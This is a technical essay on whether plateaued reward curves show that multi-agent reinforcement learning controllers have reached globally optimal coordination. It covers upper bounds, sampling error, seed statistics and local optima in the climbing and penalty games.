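# Reward curves as evidence that a multi-agent controller has reached a globally good solution

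## What a reward curve shows and what a certificate would need

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase later rewards. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once in the same environment, often as a team with a common reward. Researchers have applied it to drone fleets, warehouse robots and road traffic. One run of the task is called an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Researchers usually show training progress with a reward curve, which plots average return against training time. The curve typically starts low, climbs and levels off.

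A flat reward curve does not by itself certify that the agents have found a good way of working together, let alone the best one, although people who train multi-agent controllers often offer it as evidence. The return can level off far below the best achievable value. A return that reaches a known upper limit does certify global quality, because no other behaviour can score higher. That conclusion holds only for the reward as written, and only up to sampling error, because measured returns are averages over a finite number of episodes.

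In Farama's *Simple Spread*, a standard test problem, three robots on a flat floor should each end up at a different one of three landmarks, without being told which. An episode lasts 25 steps by default. At each step, the team loses points equal to the sum of the distances from each landmark to its nearest robot, and a robot that bumps into another loses one point. In *Learning to Lead Themselves*, Kamthan (2025) trained agents on this problem as a stand-in for delivery drones and treated reward plots as the "primary indicators" of learning and performance. The average reward, smoothed over 100 episodes, hardly moved for the first 200 episodes, rose steeply until about episode 500, and stayed roughly level until training ended at episode 1,500. What do those last thousand episodes show about how well the robots divide up the landmarks?

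### The problem that the team solves

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. All agents receive one joint reward, but, as *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) explains, each decides on its own what to do next, without seeing the full state or the other agents' observations. Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, write the model for n agents as

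⟨S, {A_i}, P, R, {O_i}, O, γ⟩

- S is the set of states. For the robots, a state records where every robot and landmark is and how fast each robot is moving.
- A_i is the set of actions open to agent i: stay, or move left, right, up or down.
- P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) is the probability of each next state, given the present state s_t and the joint action a_t, which lists what all the agents do at step t.
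- R(s_t, a_t) is the shared reward.
- O_i is the set of observations that agent i can receive, and O is the rule that links observations to states. Farama's version has a setting under which a robot sees only its nearest neighbours.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times its face value, so later rewards count less.

A policy π_i is agent i's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed and done so far. The policies of all agents taken together form the joint policy π = (π_1, …, π_n), also called the controller. Its quality is its expected return over T steps:

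J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ], summed from t = 0 to T − 1

E is the average over all sources of randomness, such as the starting positions and any random choices the policies make. Each joint policy has exactly one value of J. The goal of training is to find a joint policy π* that maximizes J.

### What the curve plots

Nobody can compute J exactly outside small problems with known dynamics. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a single agent as a sequence of policies π_0, π_1, π_2, ..., each with a true return that the experimenter does not know and that may rise or fall from one policy to the next. The experimenter has only the mean return over a sample of episodes. The same holds for a team, so a reward curve is a noisy estimate of J for a controller that keeps changing.

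The sample often comes from recent training episodes. A larger sample reduces noise but mixes episodes from different policies. Kamthan's agents updated their policies after every episode, so each point on a curve with a 100-episode window averages the results of about a hundred successive controllers and doesn't measure the performance of any single one.

The meaning of a reward curve also depends on whether the agents were still exploring. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, separate two quantities that papers plot under similar labels. The training return, which they call the online return, adds up the rewards that agents collect while they learn, so it includes any reward lost to actions they take only to explore. To measure the evaluation return, the experimenter periodically freezes the policy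 and runs it in new episodes, usually without exploration. In tests with two common algorithms, the evaluation return was somewhat smoother and higher, but Vandergrift and colleagues expect a much larger difference where a single exploratory action can derail an agent.

That would suggest that training curves underestimate the return, but Echevarrieta and colleagues cite earlier work in which estimates from training data were too optimistic compared with separate validation episodes. Without an evaluation, a reader cannot tell whether a training curve lies above or below the return of the deployed controller. The evaluation return is the relevant quantity for judging a finished controller. If the robots keep learning on the job, the training return is more informative, because the bumps they cause while exploring are real. Either way, an estimate should come with a confidence interval and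 results from several seeds (independent training runs).

### Local optimum, Nash equilibrium, global optimum

Suppose the noise is gone and J really has stopped rising. The controller may still be any of several things.

Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, call a joint policy π* globally optimal if

J(π*) ≥ J(π) for every allowed joint policy π.

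A weaker condition looks at one agent at a time. Write π_{−i} for the policies of all agents except i. The joint policy π* is a Nash equilibrium of the team if

J(π*_i, π*_{−i}) ≥ J(π_i, π*_{−i}) for every agent i and every alternative policy π_i.

No agent can then raise the team's return by changing alone. Two robots can easily get into this position if each starts beside one landmark and heads for the landmark beside the other robot. In a long enough episode, neither can raise the return by turning back alone, because both would finish at the same landmark and leave the other uncovered. The team would do better from the first step if both robots stayed where they started.

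A local optimum is a joint policy that no small change improves, even if several agents make small changes together. Some writers, including Sinha and colleagues, also use the term for a Nash equilibrium. But a robot at a local optimum may still gain from a large change of plan, and two robots at a Nash equilibrium may gain from small changes made together, though neither gains alone. Every global optimum meets both conditions, but a policy that meets both may not be a global optimum, even in a tiny problem. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) contains a two-agent example with a strict local optimum of value 1 and a global optimum of value 2.

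A global optimum is the best of the allowed controllers, so a claim that a controller is globally optimal is incomplete until it specifies which controllers are allowed. Sinha and colleagues study agents with a small, fixed memory and point out that the best policy for such agents may perform worse than the best policy for agents that remember everything. Similarly, a central computer that sees the whole floor and steers all three robots can do at least as well as any three robots that decide separately.

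For a team with one shared reward, that is all the claim needs, because J gives every joint policy a single number and any two numbers can be compared. When interests differ, each agent i has its own return J_i. One joint policy may be better for the first robot and another for the second, and the returns alone don't determine which is better overall. Someone has to choose a standard, such as the sum of the returns, the return of the worst-off agent or, in a contest, how little an opponent gains by playing the best response to the policy. It is easy to make this choice without noticing. Farama's default settings give half the weight to the shared distance term and half to individual collision penalties, so the robots' rewards can differ after a collision. Kamthan's evaluation metric averages the reward over the agents, so it ranks controllers by total return, however unevenly that return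 is divided among the robots.

### Three inferences from curve to quality

Anyone who argues from a reward curve to the global quality of a controller makes three inferences:

1. from the plotted average to the true return J(π) of the controller under judgment;
2. from that return to the best possible return J(π*);
3. from the reward to the task that the reward stands for.

To estimate the controller's true return, which the reward curve only approximates, the experimenter can freeze the controller and run it for many more episodes. In *Influence-Optimistic Local Values for Multiagent Planning* (2015), for instance, 10,000 simulations of a fixed joint policy gave an accurate estimate of its value.

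**From the true return to the best possible return.** Here more episodes do not help. Let U be any number that no allowed joint policy can exceed. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) ≤ U

and if U − J(π) is at most ε, the controller is within ε of the best. Every point on a reward curve, however precisely someone has measured it, estimates a return that some policy achieved. It belongs at the left end of the chain, as a lower bound on J(π*). A longer curve adds lower bounds. U has to come from somewhere else.

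Sometimes the upper bound comes from the reward itself. Distances are never negative, so the three robots can never score above 0. That bound is valid but loose, because robots that do not start on the landmarks lose points while travelling to them. A plateau below 0 therefore does not show how much of the shortfall is unavoidable travel and how much is poor coordination. *Influence-Optimistic Local Values for Multiagent Planning* starts from a similar bound, which assumes the maximum reward at every stage. That bound was also 0 in its problem, and the paper replaces it with a much more informative one.

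Tighter upper bounds on the return usually come from an easier version of the problem. If the robots could share everything they see, they could still ignore the extra information, so the best return with sharing is at least as high as the best return without it. *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (2024) obtains upper bounds by periodically revealing the state to the agents. On a box-pushing benchmark, it reports policies with values 1% below the bound for tasks of up to 100 steps. This small gap supports a claim of near-optimality, which a training curve cannot do.

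Comparison with other trained controllers is a poor substitute for a certificate. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues, 2014) notes that the results of other approximate methods are only lower bounds, so beating them cannot reveal that a method has failed to find a good solution. If five algorithms all send the robots to each other's landmarks, their reward curves agree even though all five are wrong. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar objection to testing against rule-of-thumb maintenance plans, which are not guaranteed to be optimal either.

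People so often do without an upper bound because finding one takes too much computation. The number of joint policies grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps. Even finding a solution with a guaranteed limit on its error is NEXP-complete, which rules out an efficient method for the general case. These are worst-case results, and Oliehoek and colleagues solve many small problems exactly. For large teams with neural-network policies, an exact optimum is usually infeasible to compute.

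Under stated assumptions, a certificate closes the gap between a reward curve and a claim about how good the policy is. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds for a single learning agent. A return certificate is a confidence interval for the current policy's return. An optimality certificate bounds how far that return can lie below the best one. Good evaluation data can supply the interval, but the bound needs more because the learner observes only samples of its own return, never the distance to the optimum. The definition in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) requires the bound to hold with probability at least 1 − δ for a chosen small δ. Steier adds that in safety-sensitive settings it is insufficient to report after the fact that "the algorithm converged".

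Dann and colleagues obtain both certificates from one set of data. Their algorithm for small, finite problems tracks which models of the environment remain plausible given the agent's observations. An optimistic calculation over these models yields an upper bound on the best return, and a pessimistic one yields a lower bound on the current policy's return. The difference between them bounds the policy's shortfall. They also require the bounds to shrink as data accumulate, because a bound equal to the largest possible shortfall would always be valid but uninformative. The calculation uses records of states, actions and outcomes, which a plot of returns does not contain.

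Sampling error remains even when the best return is known. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) scales scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the optimal policy gets 1. Both the score and the optimal reference come from simulated episodes, so a near-optimal policy can score slightly above 1 by chance. A claim that a policy reaches the limit therefore has to mean that it does so within the measurement error.

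Oliehoek and colleagues describe robots that clear rubbish from an office, and note that an optimal joint policy leads to the expected behaviour if the designers have specified the rewards properly. That condition is easy to break, because designers also write rewards to make learning easier. If the landmark robots received a reward only when all three landmarks were covered, their early random movement would almost never be rewarded, and they would have little to learn from. Reward shaping adds rewards for progress, such as getting closer to a target. The distance term in *Simple Spread* gives this kind of step-by-step guidance.

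Distance and coverage can rank two outcomes differently, though. Farama counts a landmark as covered when a robot is within 0.1 of it. Three robots that each stop 0.11 short lose 0.33 per step in distance and cover no landmarks. If two robots sit exactly on their landmarks and the third stays 0.5 away, the team covers two landmarks but loses 0.5 per step, so it gets a lower reward than the team that covers none.

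A task-level measure computed separately from the reward catches this. Kamthan defines one, the share of landmarks covered, and *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026) reports how often agents reach the goal, because episode return is hard to interpret. Han, Zhang and Meng (2026) argue in *Policy Optimality Measurement for Multi-Vehicle Decision-Making* that a converged return curve proves only that the algorithm has overfitted to a hand-made reward. That goes too far, since a flat curve is no better evidence of overfitting than of success. But their traffic examples include controllers with a perfect success rate whose vehicles simply wait instead of negotiating, so a task-level measure needs to be chosen as carefully as the reward.

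## Reading the curve correctly

A reward curve can be smooth and level even when agents coordinate badly, though researchers still treat this shape as a sign that training has succeeded. The 100-episode average reward for Kamthan's landmark robots never rises above about −110. Kamthan suggests that either the training method keeps encouraging some randomness in the robots' actions, or two robots sometimes compete for the same landmark. Making the robots always take their preferred action would stop the random moves but not a habit of competing for landmarks. Both lower the same average, so the curve cannot be used to tell them apart.

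Kamthan also reports that the robots covered all three landmarks in 91% of episodes. That figure doesn't describe the plateau, because it comes from five other runs of only 100 training episodes each. On the long curve, the robots were still acting almost at random at episode 100, which is hard to reconcile with 91% coverage. Neither result shows how often the controller at episode 1,500 covers the landmarks.

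*Margin Play* (Leitão Filho, Lima and colleagues, 2026) simulates a dispute over offshore oil in Brazil. The six learning agents are the federal government, a state government, an oil company, two regulators and the local communities. The paper concludes from a 200-episode moving average of each agent's return that every agent "reaches a stable plateau after approximately 2,000 episodes", out of 10,000 per scenario, and describes the learned behaviour as equilibria. The plateaus do not establish an equilibrium, because each curve plots only what an agent earns from its current behaviour, not what it would earn by switching.

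The level of a training curve can mislead too. In the scenario that Leitão Filho and colleagues favour, the state's welfare index settled above 2.10 during training but was 1.969 in a later evaluation. That drop of at least 0.13 is nearly half the scenario's 0.29 lead over the reference scenario in the evaluation.

Berseth (2026), in *Agentick*, judges a plateau more carefully. The benchmark has 37 grid-world tasks at four levels of difficulty, and Berseth trained a separate policy for each of the 148 combinations, for 2 million steps each. Only one agent learns in each task, and any others follow scripts. Average success on the smoothed curves rose by 0.086 between 0.5 and 1 million steps, by 0.048 over the next half million and by 0.016 over the last, when 36 of the 37 tasks changed by at most 0.10. Berseth describes this as supporting the choice to stop at 2 million steps "but not proving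 strict convergence", since longer training or another algorithm might still change the results. On the hardest level, average success was 0.209 at both 1.5 and 2 million steps, so the curve had flattened while the agents still failed about four times out of five.

Berseth's curves are much less reliable as a measure of how good the policies are. They end at an average success of 0.393, while the final evaluation, with 25 episodes per policy, gives 0.196. Part of the difference comes from missing data, because Berseth recovered only 126 of the 148 curves, and the missing ones all belong to the two hardest levels. But even if those 22 policies never succeeded, the average over all 148 would be about 0.33. The layouts may also contribute to the difference, because the benchmark uses different ones for training and for the final evaluation.

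### The choices behind a plot

Switching exploration off changes the controller being tested. Late in training, Kamthan's robots chose their preferred action about 91–92% of the time. Three robots make 75 choices in a 25-step episode, so about six depart from the preferred action. Removing these departures does not always raise the return. In *Margin Play*, the welfare index was lower when the agents acted without randomness. Randomness can be useful because two identical robots that meet in a corridor may block each other forever if both always dodge the same way. It is safest to evaluate the controller with the exploration setting it will have in use.

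**Smoothing.** Averaging over a long window hides short failures. If the landmark robots' return drops from −110 to −210 for ten episodes and then recovers, a 100-episode average falls by only 10. A sudden improvement also takes 100 episodes to show in full, so a reader may mistake one jump for steady learning.

**Episodes per point.** Berseth recorded one episode per point, which the agent either solved or failed, then averaged each point with the 30 before it. For a policy that solves 40% of episodes, the standard error of such an average is about 0.09 if the episodes are independent, so the curve can easily move by 0.1 without any change in the policy. Averaging four times as many episodes would halve the standard error. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2021) compared nine algorithms on 25 team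 tasks and, in most of them, used 100 episodes at each of 41 points.

**Last or best checkpoint.** A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved during training. *Ferrofluid Shape Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Czubarow, Terpin and D'Andrea, 2026) describes a single controller trained to shape a drop of magnetic liquid by varying the current in one electromagnet. The return is the best overlap between the liquid's outline and a target outline, averaged over seven consecutive camera images. A perfect match scores 1.

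For a star with three rays, the return averaged 0.774 over the last 50 training episodes of each of three runs, while the policy was still changing. Czubarow and colleagues then froze the last checkpoint of each run and tested it for 50 episodes, and the average return was 0.658. The policies chose their actions with some randomness in both cases, so exploration does not explain the drop. The liquid came close enough to the target in 149 of the 150 training episodes but only 98 of the 150 evaluation episodes.

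Czubarow and colleagues point out that performance fluctuates during training, so a final checkpoint may fall below the recent average. But fluctuation alone should also put some final checkpoints above it, and the final evaluation was lower for all eight targets for which they give both averages, so something else may be involved. For instance, a frozen policy can't adjust to slow changes in the liquid or the equipment, as a policy that is still learning can. Whatever the cause, the final evaluation is the relevant figure for anyone who plans to use a frozen controller.

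Choosing the best checkpoint avoids an unlucky last update, but it biases the reported return upward. Papoudakis and colleagues report the highest average return among 41 evaluation points. If the true return were the same at every point, the highest estimate would still be about two standard errors above it on average. The experimenter can remove this bias by choosing the checkpoint on one set of episodes and measuring its return on a fresh set.

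When runs reach very different returns, a plot of every run is more informative than any average. In one two-agent game with a maximum return of 275, an algorithm averaged 195 over Papoudakis and colleagues' five runs. The published mean and spread fit individual returns of 275, 275, 175, 125 and 125, none of which equals the mean. The median, 175, would not show that two runs found the best solution, and the maximum would not show that the other three missed it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a common compromise, the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of runs before averaging. This reduces the influence of outliers, but a rare failed run may be what the controller's user needs to know about.

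### What a handful of seeds can support

More evaluation episodes give a better estimate for one trained controller. They do not show what would happen if someone trained it again with a different seed. For n training runs with mean X̄ and standard deviation s, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple 95% confidence interval:

X̄ ± t · s/√n

The multiplier t is 4.30 for three runs and 2.78 for five, and it approaches 1.96 as the number of runs grows. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026), which uses 1.96, distinguishes the standard deviation, which describes how much the runs differ from one another, from the interval, which describes how uncertain their mean is. The two are easy to confuse. Papoudakis and colleagues label the spread of 67.82 around the mean of 195 as a 95% confidence interval, but it equals the standard deviation of the five returns above. The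 formula gives ±94, an interval that extends past the game's maximum of 275. The formula is unreliable here because there are so few runs and their returns cluster at separate values.

The multiplier used to calculate a 95% confidence interval can change the conclusion. For the three-ray star, the final evaluation had a mean of 0.658 and a standard deviation of 0.073 across three runs. With a multiplier of 1.96, the interval runs from 0.58 to 0.74 and excludes the late-training average of 0.774. With 4.30, the appropriate value for three runs, the interval runs from 0.48 to 0.84 and includes that average. The drop from 0.774 to 0.658 is clear for those three controllers taken together, because Czubarow and colleagues tested each one 50 times, but three runs are too few to show that the training method produces such a drop on average.

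The table shows what different numbers of runs can establish.

| Training runs (n) | Half-width of the 95% interval, in standard deviations | Smallest possible p-value when comparing two algorithms with n runs each | Highest failure rate still plausible if all n runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 | 0.10 | 63% |
| 5 | 1.24 | 0.008 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.00001 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.47 | below 0.00001 | 14% |

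The p-values are for a two-sided test that uses only the ranking of the runs, and they assume the clearest possible result, in which every run of one algorithm beats every run of the other. With five runs each, there are 252 ways to divide the ten ranks between the algorithms, and two of them separate the algorithms completely, so p = 2/252, or about 0.008. With three runs each, the test can never reach the usual threshold of 0.05. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) reports complete separation with five runs each for two ways of governing a group of agents, but after correction for the study's 15 comparisons, even that result no longer reached 0.05.

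The last column uses 95% confidence. If a method fails in 45% of training runs, five successes in a row will still happen about one time in twenty.

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, includes 20 training runs per method on eight tasks. The half-width of the interval fell from about 90% of the mean with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, then shrank little with more seeds. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first runs happened to give similar results. On the hardest tasks, the half-width was still about 30% of the mean with all 20 seeds because the agent occasionally failed to learn a useful policy.

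Five runs can support a claim that one algorithm beats another by a wide margin, if the researchers planned that single comparison in advance. Comparing averages alone is much riskier. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites earlier work on Atari games in which comparisons of five-run averages gave false positives more than half the time. One good run shows that a method can succeed, but even 20 good runs are consistent with a failure rate of 14%.

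Further training runs don't help someone judge a single finished controller, so the effort should go into test episodes. The word "seed" can obscure the difference between the two. Berseth's 25 seeds set the layouts for testing one trained policy, so the resulting intervals don't include variation between training runs.

### Reporting practice in 2022 and since

In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) examined 75 papers from 2016 to 2022 on cooperative multi-agent learning. About half reported a mean and 19% a median, while 27% did not specify how they had combined their results. A third gave no measure of uncertainty, and only about a fifth gave a 95% confidence interval. Many did not report how often they had evaluated the agents or over how many episodes. Most used few training runs.

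These omissions made results hard to compare. Papers reported different win rates for the same algorithm, QMIX, on the same StarCraft battle map, even when the game version and training time matched. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed published data on 14 of these maps. QMIX clearly beat an older algorithm, VDN, on the full set, but on a subset of six maps the two performed equally well and VDN learned faster, so researchers who choose maps after seeing the results can affect which algorithm looks better.

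Gorsane and colleagues proposed a standard protocol:

- Train each algorithm ten times, for 2 million steps, or for 20 million if it learns only from fresh experience.
- Every 10,000 steps, run 32 evaluation episodes and report the mean return with a 95% confidence interval.
- Take the best joint policy found during training and evaluate it over 320 episodes.
- Report a task-level measure, such as the win rate, alongside the return.
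- Combine results across tasks with the interquartile mean, and estimate its uncertainty by resampling the runs many times.
- Publish the settings, the code and the raw data.

The protocol makes comparisons between algorithms fairer, but it does not measure how far any of them falls short of the best possible return. It rescales each return G to

(G − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

where the lowest and highest returns come from the algorithms in the comparison. The best of them scores 1 even if all of them are poor. In one of Papoudakis and colleagues' games, all nine algorithms ended up at about 50 out of a possible 250, and the best of those results would still become a 1. The protocol also asks for an "optimality gap", but a gap computed from these scores is a distance from the best competitor.

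Evaluation practice in recent papers is mixed. Czubarow and colleagues tested frozen controllers separately from training, but used three runs per target. Berseth reported confidence intervals and used a fixed set of test episodes, but trained only one policy for each task and difficulty. Leitão Filho and colleagues appear to have used a single training run per scenario. The experiments in *CRAX* used twice as many seeds as the protocol recommends. These papers show that some researchers still used few runs four years after the protocol appeared, but they cannot establish a trend because they are not a representative sample and two of them concern single controllers.

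### What a reward curve can establish

The return is still worth plotting because it is the quantity that training is meant to increase. Papoudakis and colleagues give it priority over the win rate in StarCraft battles for this reason, although the two measures are not always consistent. Plotting the curve also takes almost no extra work, because training produces the data anyway, and its slope helps researchers decide whether more training is worthwhile. Berseth's policies, for example, improved from 0.226 to 0.287 between 500,000 and 2 million steps, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and a strong hand-written program scores 1.

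Reward curves are especially useful for detecting failure. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, the best of Papoudakis and colleagues' algorithms reached a return of about 49, while four others stayed below 1. We can tell that those four failed without knowing the best possible return. Comparing trained and untrained policies can also show that learning has occurred. All 60 of the final ferrofluid policies had a higher average return than untrained policies with the same target.

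When the maximum return is known, a measured return can show whether a controller is globally optimal for that reward. Papoudakis and colleagues included simple games in which two agents each choose one of three actions, receive a shared payoff from a table, and repeat this for 25 rounds. In the penalty game, the highest payoff in the table is 10, so no controller can score more than 250, even one that directs both agents centrally. In the version without a penalty, eight of the nine algorithms scored exactly 250 in every run, so those controllers are globally optimal. This is true whether or not their reward curves had flattened, because a score of 250 from a single frozen controller is enough to show that it is optimal.

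Most tasks also involve chance, so the conclusion has to allow for sampling error. Let M be the known maximum return and m the lowest possible return. If a frozen controller reaches M in all N fresh test episodes, then with 95% confidence the probability p that it falls short in a new episode is at most about 3/N. Its expected return J(π) therefore satisfies

J(π) ≥ M − p(M − m)

With 320 episodes, p is at most about 0.9%, and the controller's expected return falls short of the maximum by at most 1% of the range M − m. This holds only if the test episodes come from the same conditions in which the controller will work.

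Comparing a curve with the known maximum also shows whether a good-looking result is suboptimal. In the climbing game, the highest payoff is 11, so the maximum over 25 rounds is 275. Four algorithms scored 175 on every seed. Without a line at 275 on the plot, their results would look as convincing as those of the eight algorithms that solved the penalty game.

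## When the curve flattens at a local optimum

More training would probably not have helped the four algorithms that stopped at 175 in the climbing game. A method that improves a controller in small steps stops wherever no small step raises the return, which can be far below the best possible return.

### Two plateaus from almost the same start

*Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* contains a game small enough to work through by hand. Two agents each choose action a or b at every step. The team earns 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Let p be the probability that the first agent chooses a, and q the probability that the second does. The agents choose independently, so their average reward per step is

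J(p, q) = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 3pq

The global optimum is (1, 1), where both agents always choose a and earn 2, the largest reward in the game. At (0, 0), both always choose b and earn 1. Any other joint policy differs from (0, 0) by

J(p, q) − J(0, 0) = p(3q − 1) − q

If q is below 1/3, neither term on the right can be positive, and both are zero only at (0, 0). Every nearby policy is therefore worse, so (0, 0) is a strict local optimum. The agents would both have to change their policies a lot to escape, because the return can't exceed 1 until both choose action a more than half the time.

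Many learning methods use gradient ascent, which changes each probability in proportion to the slope of J. The slope is 3q − 1 for the first agent and 3p − 1 for the second. Each agent therefore becomes more likely to choose action a only if the other chooses it more than a third of the time.

Suppose one run starts at p = q = 0.3 and another at p = q = 0.4. Their starting returns are almost equal, 0.67 and 0.68. If each update adds 0.01 times the slope, both curves rise at every step until they flatten at step 78. The first run ends at (0, 0) with a return of 1, and the second ends at (1, 1) with a return of 2.

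Averaging over runs hides the split. The sum p + q grows if it starts above 2/3 and shrinks if it starts below, so every start with p + q < 2/3 ends at 1. If all starting points are equally likely, these make up a triangle with an area of ½ × (2/3)², or two ninths of the total. The mean curve begins at 0.75 and settles at

(2/9) × 1 + (7/9) × 2 = 16/9 ≈ 1.78

No run attains this value, because 78% of the controllers are perfect and 22% earn half of what they could. A reader could mistake it for the reward of a controller that falls 11% short of the best. The exact shares depend on how the policies represent their probabilities. A neural network would follow a different path through the same landscape, so the boundary between the two outcomes would shift.

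The local optimum exists because the agents choose separately. A central controller that picks both actions together gets a return of 2x_aa + x_bb, where x_aa is the probability that both agents play a and x_bb the probability that both play b. It can shift probability directly from (b, b) to (a, a), and each shift raises the return. Separate agents that start from (0, 0) must first pass through policies under which they often mismatch. The best return is 2 in both cases, but decentralised control makes the policy that achieves it harder to find.

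Learning can stop at an even worse point when the agent can't see the full state. In another example from the same paper, an agent chooses ℓ or r without seeing which of three states, L, M or R, the system is in. It gets a reward of 1 in L and in R. Action ℓ keeps the system in L but drives it out of R, and r does the reverse. If the agent chooses each action half the time, its return is 2/3 and the slope is exactly zero, because the benefit of ℓ in one state cancels the harm in the other. This even split is the worst possible policy, and choosing ℓ only a quarter of the time would raise the return to 10/13, or about 0.77. Noise in the updates would eventually push the agent away from the even split, but a policy that starts there can show a flat curve before it has learned anything.

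### Why the safe action wins in the climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the climbing game. *QSIM* (2026) still uses a version of it to test whether algorithms can escape local optima. Neither agent sees the other's choice, and the table gives their shared payoff.

| | Agent 1 plays u1 | Agent 1 plays u2 | Agent 1 plays u3 |
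|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2 plays u1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 2 plays u2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 2 plays u3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

An untrained partner chooses more or less at random, so agent 1 at first experiences the average of each column:

- u1: (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.33
- u2: (−30 + 7 + 0) / 3 = −7.67
- u3: (0 + 6 + 5) / 3 = 3.67

The corresponding averages for agent 2 are −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67. Action u3 has the highest average for both agents, although it can never lead to the payoff of 11. If agent 2 divides its other choices evenly, it would have to choose u1 about 65% of the time for u1 to have the highest expected payoff for agent 1. Agent 2 has no reason to do that until agent 1 does something similar.

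The game is difficult because agents that improve the payoff one switch at a time get stuck at (u2, u2). When both agents play u3 they earn 5, but agent 2 can raise this to 6 by switching to u2, and agent 1 can then raise it to 7 by doing the same. If either agent then switches on its own, the payoff falls, so (u2, u2) is a Nash equilibrium and a strict local optimum. Playing it for 25 rounds earns 175, the score at which the four algorithms stopped. A score of 125, which another algorithm reached in two runs, corresponds to 5 per round.

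Researchers call this bias towards safe actions relative overgeneralisation. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (*Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, 2013) credit the term to Wiegand and explain it with a joint-reward landscape with two peaks. The lower peak is wide, so an agent near it still does well when its partner chooses a somewhat different action. The higher peak is narrow, so a small mismatch greatly reduces the reward. An agent that judges its actions by their average reward across many partner actions will prefer the wide, lower peak.

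Panait and colleagues tested this with an evolutionary method in which each agent keeps a population of candidate actions and tests them against samples from its partner's population. The wide peak had a height of 950 and the narrow one 1,050. When each candidate met one partner action, the average result over 250 runs was 960. When each candidate met ten partner actions at first and two later, and was scored only on its best reward, the average was 1,047. If nearly every run ended on one of the two peaks, these averages imply that about 10% of runs found the higher peak in the first case and 97% in the second. The published standard deviations are consistent with this.

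One remedy, called lenience, is for agents to ignore most low rewards early on, when a low reward may only mean that the partner was exploring, and to take more of them into account later. In the climbing game, if agent 1 remembered the best payoff for each action, it would rate the three actions at 11, 7 and 6 and choose u1. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes related methods, some of which learn faster from good results than from bad ones. These methods are less reliable when the rewards involve chance, because an optimistic agent can mistake luck for good coordination.

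The safe action can be the better choice when agents explore. Suppose that each agent departs from its intended action with probability ε and then picks one of the other two at random. The expected payoff is 11 − 52ε + 45.5ε² if both intend u1, and 5 − 7ε − 8.5ε² if both intend u3. The two are equal at ε = 1/6, and u3 is better if agents depart more often than that. An algorithm that explores heavily throughout training may therefore settle on the policy that is best with exploration but far from best without it.

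A shadowed equilibrium is a good equilibrium that the agents overlook because each judges its own part in it by an unfavourable average. The idea goes back to Fulda and Ventura, in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, who define action shadowing as a situation in which one action appears better to an agent than another that is potentially superior. They prove that a cooperative team will behave optimally under three conditions:

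- Each agent learns a best response to the others.
- No agent's best response rules out the joint action that would earn the most.
- Only one joint action is optimal, so the agents can't aim for different ones.

The climbing game violates the second condition. A team can also meet the first condition at a bad equilibrium, so evidence that every agent has learned well individually isn't evidence that the team has learned well.

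In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, two of the nine joint actions earn 10, a safe one earns 2, and two failed attempts at coordination earn a penalty k. Against a partner who chooses at random, each risky action averages (10 + k)/3 and the safe one averages 2/3, so the safe action has the higher average when k is below −8. In simulations with 100 trials per setting, the agents became less likely to reach an optimal equilibrium as the penalty grew, even though the best possible return stayed the same.

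### What a centralised critic can and cannot fix

Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that observed each other's actions and learned a separate value for every cell of the payoff table. These agents did little better than the ones that ignored their partners, because they still chose actions by averaging over what they expected the partner to do.

The modern counterpart is the centralised critic. In actor-critic methods, each agent has a policy, the actor, which learns from the estimates of a second model, the critic. During training, a centralised critic takes as input what all the agents observe and do, though each agent later acts alone. Many researchers credit it with improving cooperation.

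Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that this credit is largely undeserved. They prove that an accurate centralised critic and an accurate separate critic give each agent the same policy update on average, if both base their estimates on what the agents have observed and done. A separate critic's estimates already average over the partner's behaviour. A centralised critic estimates the value of each joint action, but agent 1 can't choose agent 2's action, so agent 1's update averages over that action anyway. With random policies in the climbing game, updates from both critics move agent 1 towards u3.

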